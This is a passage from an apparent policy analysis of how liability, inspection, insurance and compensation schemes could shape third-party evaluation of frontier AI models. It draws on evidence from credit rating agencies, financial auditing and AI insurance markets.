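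The SEC gave way almost at once. Its staff issued a letter on July 22 that let Ford leave out the ratings for six months, and on November 23 they extended the exemption indefinitely, according to Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit “No Action” Letter*. It was still in force in January 2022, when ten organizations and individuals wrote to the SEC asking it to end the exemption (Americans for Financial Reform, 2022).

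The rating agencies won because the SEC's rules made their ratings hard to do without. Illinois could face a similar standoff in 2028, when the largest AI developers must start hiring auditors, who have no immunity. If the few qualified auditors all refused the work, the state would have to waive the requirement, protect the auditors, or penalize developers for not hiring an auditor when none was available. Evaluators working under voluntary agreements don't have this leverage, because if they refuse, the only result is that the public loses a report.

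### Whether liability improved the ratings

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, examines corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 and finds that rating agencies became more pessimistic after the Act. Other things being equal, the odds that a bond was rated "speculative", meaning it had a relatively high risk of default, were 1.19 times as high as before. If 30% of bonds had been speculative before the Act, this would raise the share to about 34%.

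Investors also seemed to learn less from bad news. Before the Act, a bond's price fell by an average of 1.02% after a downgrade. After the Act, the average fall was 0.65%. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves from lawsuits. An agency may be sued if it gives a high rating to a company that then defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a rating that was too low. If agencies lower ratings to be safe, investors can infer less about a company from a downgrade.

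They also found that the odds of a "false warning" were 1.84 times as high after the Act. This figure needs some caution because they counted any speculative rating as false if the bond didn't default within a year. Most speculative bonds don't default that quickly, and a speculative rating isn't a prediction that they will.

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the easier fraud lawsuits and the SEC's stronger powers, because the agencies had avoided expert liability by withholding consent. The Act also ended an arrangement that had let companies share private information with rating agencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that companies then shared less bad news and that downgrades became less timely. Some of the decline in rating quality may therefore have come from this change rather than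 from liability.

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, reached a more favorable conclusion about the same Act.

| | Dimitrov and colleagues | Jankowitsch and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 2006–2012 | 2003–2014 |
| Compared the period after the Act with | All earlier years in the sample, including the financial crisis | The years before the crisis |
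| Price reaction to downgrades after the Act | Weaker | Stronger for simple bonds, with no significant change for complex ones |

They treated bonds as complex if the borrower was a financial firm, had many lines of business or operated in many places. The choice of earlier years for comparison may explain much of the disagreement. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis, so including those years makes later reactions look weak. Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for economic conditions, but fully adjusting for such a severe crisis is hard. Jankowitsch and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Toscano that found that ratings became more informative after the Act.

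The two groups agree more about one-sided penalties. In *The Rules of the Rating Game*, an earlier version of their study, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018) found signs that agencies had become more reluctant to upgrade bonds. This caution may have hurt the agencies' clients. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar unrated companies.

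If AI evaluators responded the same way, liability would improve their reports on risks they already know how to test for. It might do little for risks that are expensive or difficult to investigate, and frontier models have many such risks. Evaluators could also protect themselves by issuing the same warning about every model, but developers would eventually stop delaying releases because of it.

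Rating agencies also get much more feedback than AI evaluators do. They rate thousands of bonds, some of which default every year, and traders react to a downgrade within days. An AI evaluator might issue ten reports a year about failures that cause a disaster once a decade, so researchers would struggle to tell whether a change in the law had made its reports better or worse.

### Lawsuits and inspections in financial auditing

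Financial auditing is probably the closest comparison to AI auditing, because the audited company pays for a signed conclusion that outsiders rely on. Researchers can't assign lawsuits at random, so they mostly compare auditors before and after a legal change, or compare auditors working under different rules.

In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to bring securities fraud lawsuits, including those against auditors. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan studied companies that had gone bankrupt and found that, after the law changed, auditors were less likely to have warned in their last report that the company might not survive (*Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, 2001). A bankruptcy without a warning is a reasonable equivalent of a missed failure. The economy and the audit market were also changing in those years, so the law may not fully explain the result.

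More liability also seems to raise prices. American auditors face greater liability for the accounts in a company's first public share offering than for its later annual accounts. In 2008 Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg reported in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* that auditors approved more cautious accounts and earned higher fees when their liability was greater.

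But limiting liability doesn't always make audits worse. In 2001, British audit firms gained the option of becoming limited liability partnerships, a new way to protect their partners' personal wealth. Clive Lennox and Bing Li reported in 2012 that they had found little sign of lower audit quality at the firms that switched. The firms themselves could still lose their assets and reputation, which may have been enough to keep them careful. The same might not be true of a small AI evaluator with few assets, or of an IVO with complete immunity.

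Auditors also avoid clients that might get them sued. Susan Shu found in 2000 that auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal risk had increased. A large company that loses its auditor can usually find another, perhaps a smaller one, but the developer of an unusually dangerous AI model might find no evaluator willing to test it.

Public inspection gives auditors a reason to be careful even if nobody sues. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect, investigate and fine the auditors of public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly. Congress didn't require this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

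Some countries refused to let in inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the inspectors could visit with auditors they could not, among those auditing foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that clients might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

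Tougher oversight may also reduce the number of inspectors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Those firms tended to do worse audits than the ones that stayed, so their clients probably benefited. Similar exits would be riskier in AI, which has only a handful of evaluators.

Inspection probably suits AI better than lawsuits do, because inspectors don't have to wait for a disaster. They can read an evaluator's logs a month after its report and ask why it skipped a test. They would have no settled standard for judging the work, but repeated inspections could help create one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers also pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. These studies could start before any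 government creates an inspection body.

### What developers do with unwelcome findings

Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut pollution because the regulator was likely to punish them. AI evaluators usually have no such regulator to enforce their findings, so much depends on what developers do voluntarily.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence of developers' responses to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Judged by the developers' own safety frameworks, 211 of these findings pointed to a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those 211 met the paper's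 criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to describe a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly link it to the finding. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

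The study measures only what the public can verify, so 14% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often developers act on serious findings. Developers may have acted on some of the other 86%. A developer may fix a problem quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. It may also have found the problem itself and already started work.

The 14% figure still matters for the hospital's lawsuit. The earlier estimate of a 45% chance that a careful test would have prevented the attack assumed a 70% chance that the developer would have acted on the finding. Replacing 70% with 14% lowers the estimate to about 9% (0.8 × 0.14 × 0.8). An evaluator's lawyer could use the Belfer study to argue that a better report would have made no difference. The hospital would then need evidence about this developer, such as a record of delaying earlier releases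 after a warning.

Thorough testing would still be worthwhile at the lower figure. The earlier calculation assumed that a report always stopped the attack, so testing prevented $15 million of expected harm. With a 14% chance that the developer acts and an 80% chance that the attacker can't switch to another model, it prevents about $1.7 million, nearly seven times its extra cost of $250,000. Making developers respond to findings could increase this benefit more than making evaluators liable. For example, a law could require a developer to say within 30 days what it had done about each serious finding, with a confidential version for the regulator where publication would help attackers.

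A narrow scope can weaken even a compulsory audit. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have covered too little to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

The Belfer study covers problems that evaluators found, so it can't show how often they missed one. There seems to be no well-documented case in which serious harm later proved an outside AI evaluator's clean report wrong. The nearest example is from a developer's own review. Anthropic's first search for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests missed one that it disclosed in September. In Gujarat, the colleges typically repeated an auditor's measurements about ten days after the visit, but a missed failure in an AI model might take years to be discovered. If nobody ever exploits it, the evaluator may never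 learn of its mistake.

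## Insurance and the supply of independent evaluators

Most evaluators couldn't pay for the harm caused by a serious failure they missed, so injured people would depend on the evaluators' insurance. The largest known limit offered by a specialist AI insurer is $50 million, 5% of the $1 billion in property damage that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic. Specialist insurers also sell mainly to companies that build or use AI. If evaluators can't buy enough cover, liability may determine which organizations do this work.

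### How an evaluator's insurance works

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers claims that a professional's mistake caused someone a loss. The evaluator pays the first part of a claim, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Legal fees often count toward that limit. When they do, an evaluator with $5 million of cover that spends $2 million on lawyers would have $3 million left to pay the claim.

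Many errors and omissions (E&O) policies exclude bodily injury and property damage. A company's general liability policy normally covers these but often excludes professional mistakes. If a patient died because an evaluator missed a model's hacking ability, each insurer could cite its own exclusion and refuse to pay the family. Injured people have the strongest negligence claims, so an evaluator needs an E&O policy that expressly covers injuries.

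Errors and omissions (E&O) policies are usually "claims-made", meaning the policy that applies is the one in force when someone makes the claim, which may be years after the evaluator did the work. Suppose an evaluator misses a failure in 2027 and a hospital sues it in 2030. The 2030 policy pays if it covers work done in 2027. But the evaluator has no cover if its insurer added an AI exclusion in 2029, or if the evaluator closed in 2028 without buying extra time to report claims. An evaluator that finds its own mistake should tell its current insurer at once, because next year's insurer will probably refuse to cover a problem the evaluator already knew about.

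To set a premium, an insurer estimates the average payout and adds its costs and profit. In the earlier example, basic testing carried a 2% chance of a disaster that would use up a $50 million policy, so a careless evaluator would cost its insurer $1 million per evaluation on average. Under negligence law, a careful one would cost little beyond legal fees. An insurer that can't tell careful evaluators from careless ones, and expects half its customers to be careless, has to charge each about $500,000 per evaluation, which is the evaluator's entire fee.

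To charge careful evaluators less, the insurer has to check their work. It could read their test logs or pay another team to repeat a sample of the tests. Asking questions on the application form is cheaper. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, discussed both such questions and outright exclusions with insurers at Lloyd's of London. A careless evaluator can still give reassuring answers on the form, and few insurers employ anyone who could judge whether 200 attempts at a break-in were enough.

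Insurers know little about AI developers either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think tank report, recommends that governments license independent verification organizations, partly so that insurers can learn how risky a company's AI is. This could bring evaluators a lot of business, but insurers would still need a way to judge the evaluators.

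A small market is also hard to insure. If ten evaluators each paid $500,000 a year, a single $50 million claim would use up ten years of premiums. Doctors in several American states set up their own insurers in the 1970s when commercial insurers withdrew, but thousands of doctors shared the losses.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI and therefore covered it by default, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers are now uneasy because an AI system can repeat one error thousands of times before anyone notices, and because they have few past losses to base prices on (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

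In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of those requests by April. The applicants include AIG, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway.

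Insurers that are permitted to exclude AI may not do so. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, neither the lawyer nor the drafter interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) knew how many insurers would exclude AI. The lawyer, Alana McMullin, thought some might cover it for a higher premium, since a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive to customers.

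The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote the most worrying exclusion for evaluators, which is meant for E&O and two other kinds of policy. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text, which excludes claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". The hospital's claim arises from a criminal's use of AI, so the exclusion would apply even if the evaluator had never used AI. An AI evaluator with this exclusion in its policy would have almost no cover for its main work.

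No leading court decision yet shows how judges will read these exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by asking for a clause that expressly covers AI testing. It should read the clause closely, because Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that such additions can limit cover to the situations they list.

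The hospital's insurer may be the first to pay. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and many insurers treat an AI-driven attack like any other. If the hospital had a $10 million cyber policy, that would cover half of its $20 million loss, and the hospital would bear the rest until it won a claim against someone. The insurer could then sue the developer or the evaluator to recover its $10 million, much as a German health insurer sued TÜV Rheinland over breast implants. Cyber insurers have more money and patience for lawsuits than most victims, so the first serious lawsuit against an evaluator may well come from one.

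### What specialist insurers offer

A few new companies specialize in AI risks. The table compares their limits with the cover OpenAI has reportedly bought for itself.

| Insurer or customer | Maximum cover | What it covers | Share of a $1 billion loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testudo | $8.5 million | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | 0.85% |
| Armilla AI | $25 million | AI that performs badly, gives false answers or breaks regulations | 2.5% |
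| AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) | $50 million | AI agents | 5% |
| OpenAI's own insurance | About $300 million | Emerging AI risks | 30% |

The Testudo figure comes from Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*, and the others come from CSIS. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage as reinsurers struggle* gives Armilla's limit as $25 million "or more". None of the three insurers appears to advertise a policy for organizations that evaluate frontier models, so an evaluator would probably have to negotiate its own terms or rely on an ordinary E&O policy.

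Two of these insurers also evaluate AI systems. Armilla AI includes an independent certification of the customer's AI system in each policy. AIUC, which raised $15 million from investors in 2025, combines insurance, audits and certification, according to Fortune (2025). If an insurer's own audit misses a failure, the insurer may have to pay the resulting claim, so it has a stronger reason to be thorough than an evaluator who only earns a fee. But an insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $50 million or $1 billion, so it has little financial reason to look harder for the failures that could do the most damage.

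Evaluators' budgets are small by comparison. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits, wants $13 million to employ 14 people for two years and had raised $7.5 million by January (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI doesn't do audits itself, but its target budget of $6.5 million a year gives an idea of what a small expert organization costs. If a court assigned an evaluator of that size a quarter of the blame for a $1 billion disaster, the evaluator would owe $250 million, more than 38 years of its budget.

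### Who could afford the risk

Liability affects each kind of evaluator differently. The table shows how each might respond if negligence law applied without a cap.

| Evaluator | What it could lose | Likely response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small nonprofit | Its savings, perhaps a year's spending | Ask the developer for an indemnity, or avoid the riskiest tests |
| University | Its endowment and insurance | Require legal approval, or refuse |
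| Specialist company | Its investors' money | Buy what cover it can and raise its fees |
| Large accounting or testing company | Far more than the others | Accept the work if the fee is high enough and the contract limits its liability |
| Government institute | Usually little, because many claims against governments fail | Continue testing |

Large companies have a clear advantage under negligence law because they can afford lawyers, better records and more insurance. Compulsory insurance would increase that advantage. Strict liability might instead drive out mid-sized organizations, such as a specialist company that could lose all $30 million it has in the bank.

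Immunity would help small evaluators most, but only if they could get a license. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's subcontractors might not share its immunity, so a university laboratory would probably do better to lend its researchers to the licensed company than to work as a subcontractor. The company would then control the work.

Brundage and colleagues see universities as a large source of people with the right technical skills, and suggest that graduate students and professors could do audits for extra income. But a university's insurance may not cover private work, so a student paid $10,000 to help with an audit could personally face a claim for millions. That risk could discourage academics from auditing. An audit company could solve this by adding the student to its own policy.

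Evaluators that can't buy insurance may have to ask the developer to indemnify them, which would add to the pressure they already feel. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her that they must be careful because they want developers to "let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). A developer that could also withdraw its indemnity from future work would have even more influence over them. The indemnity might not be worth much after a huge disaster either, because the same victims would be suing the developer, whose insurance might cover less than a third of their losses.

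### Whether there are enough evaluators

Nobody has published a reliable count of the organizations that can evaluate frontier models. Developers have named only a handful that get deep access. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo Research team at OpenAI have six people each. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, but many of them may never do an audit.

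Industry groups told California legislators that virtually no AI auditors existed. That is an exaggeration if people who test models count as auditors, but it is close to the truth for teams that could audit a whole developer. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs experts who match the developer's team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the work of the unmatched roles. Kahn reports that developers often hire away people with the right mix of skills.

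A rough calculation suggests the shortage is mainly of people rather than money. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took about half a person-year of work, so ten such assessments a year would need only about five people. If a full audit instead needed 15 people for six months, ten audits a year would need 75 people. At AVERI's planned cost of about $464,000 per person, those people would cost about $35 million a year, which is small for companies that spend billions on AI. It would be much harder to find 75 suitable people willing to turn down jobs at those companies.

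Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that few people will train as auditors until someone has to hire them. A law that takes effect in two years gives accounting firms a reason to recruit specialists now and investors some confidence that there will be customers. An early version of California's SB 53 would have delayed its audit requirement until 2030 so that the industry could grow, while Illinois chose 2028 for its own requirement.

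The reply is convincing about the number of auditors, but less so about their quality. Gujarat's audit mandate supported plenty of pollution auditors, but many reported false readings. Brundage and colleagues want demand to grow steadily, but warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages corner-cutting. They suggest a system of credentials whose standards rise over time, and mixed teams from large firms and specialist organizations. Brundage told Kahn that such a "dream team" might combine people from an audit firm, a security testing company, a safety nonprofit and a university.

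California will soon know more about how many evaluators are available. In September, Newsom signed AB 1405, which is separate from SB 813 and creates a public register of evaluators. If only three have registered by the time a mandate is due to start, legislators could require narrower audits at first.

### Paying for what insurance can't cover

Suppose a missed failure does $1 billion in harm, and a court assigns a careless evaluator 25% of the blame. The evaluator owes $250 million but has only $5 million. Assume the developer pays its own $750 million and doesn't have to cover the evaluator's share.

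| Remedy | Who pays the $250 million | The evaluator's remaining reason to test well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Evaluator $5 million; victims bear $245 million | Its own $5 million |
| Compulsory cover of $50 million | Insurer $50 million; evaluator $5 million; victims bear $195 million | Its own $5 million, and a lower premium if the insurer checks its work |
| Insured liability capped at $25 million | Insurer $25 million; victims bear $225 million | A lower premium if the insurer checks its work |
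| Compensation pool funded by developers | Pool $250 million | None, unless the pool can recover money from careless evaluators |
| Government backstop above $50 million of cover | Insurer $50 million; taxpayers $200 million | A lower premium if the insurer checks its work |
| Public evaluator | Victims probably bear most of it, unless the government agrees to pay | Public scrutiny and professional pride |

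Compulsory insurance works only if insurers offer it. European notified bodies must already carry liability insurance, but if legislators required every AI evaluator to carry $50 million in coverage today, developers might have nobody to hire. Governments could first decide which AI exclusions they will allow in insurance policies, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, so that insurers know which gaps they can fill by selling new policies.

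Insurers also might not make evaluators more careful. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and set only shallow security requirements. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks. CSIS thinks AI insurers could do better with shared data on incidents and independent checks on their customers. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and AI evaluators need coverage sooner than that.

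A liability cap makes the evaluator's risk insurable but leaves more of the victims' losses uncompensated. Under the negligence rule in the earlier example, an evaluator needed about $12.5 million at stake for thorough testing to be the better choice. A $25 million cap would leave enough at stake, and at least two specialist insurers already offer that much cover to other customers. Once the evaluator is insured, though, its incentive to test thoroughly depends on whether its premium rises when it tests badly. The insurer could also preserve some of that incentive by making the evaluator pay the first few hundred thousand dollars of each claim.

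A developer-funded pool could pay the $225 million that the cap leaves uncovered. Charging the roughly five developers that would need an IVO 1% of their AI spending would raise at least about $167 million a year, so the pool would reach $1 billion within six years. Developers could instead promise to contribute $200 million each after a disaster. American nuclear operators have a similar obligation under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. They buy private insurance and share any accident costs that exceed it. The arrangement also covers contractors who are partly to blame.

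CSIS doubts that the nuclear model suits AI, because the United States has only about a hundred reactors, in known places, while a faulty AI model can cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This difference is a serious problem for deciding which losses count, but less of one for collecting the money, since there are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators.

A pool could also pay people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls no-fault compensation the "net", alongside the "stick" of lawsuits and the "carrot" of immunity in exchange for safeguards such as audits. The hospital could then be paid even if a licensed evaluator was immune from lawsuits. To preserve some incentive to be careful, the pool could charge developers more when evaluators find unresolved problems, and recover up to $25 million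 from a careless evaluator. Without those rules, a developer that skimped on safety would share most of the cost with its competitors.

With a government backstop, taxpayers bear the largest losses. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after terrorist bombings in London drove insurers out of the market, and the United States created a similar program after the September 11 attacks. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI. A backstop could lead insurers to offer more cover, but it wouldn't by itself give victims a right to payment, because an evaluator's insurer pays only when the evaluator is liable. Taxpayers would also be protecting some of the world's richest companies unless the government charged for the cover or recovered the money from them later.

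A public institute could evaluate AI systems without having to sell reports to developers. People harmed by a failure it missed would still need a source of compensation, because American law bars many claims against the federal government, including most claims over careless false statements. Legislators could waive that protection or have a compensation pool pay instead. They would also have to pay enough to compete with developers for staff, and protect the institute from officials who wanted a favorable result. An outside team could repeat a sample of the institute's tests each year and report to the legislature on what the institute had missed.
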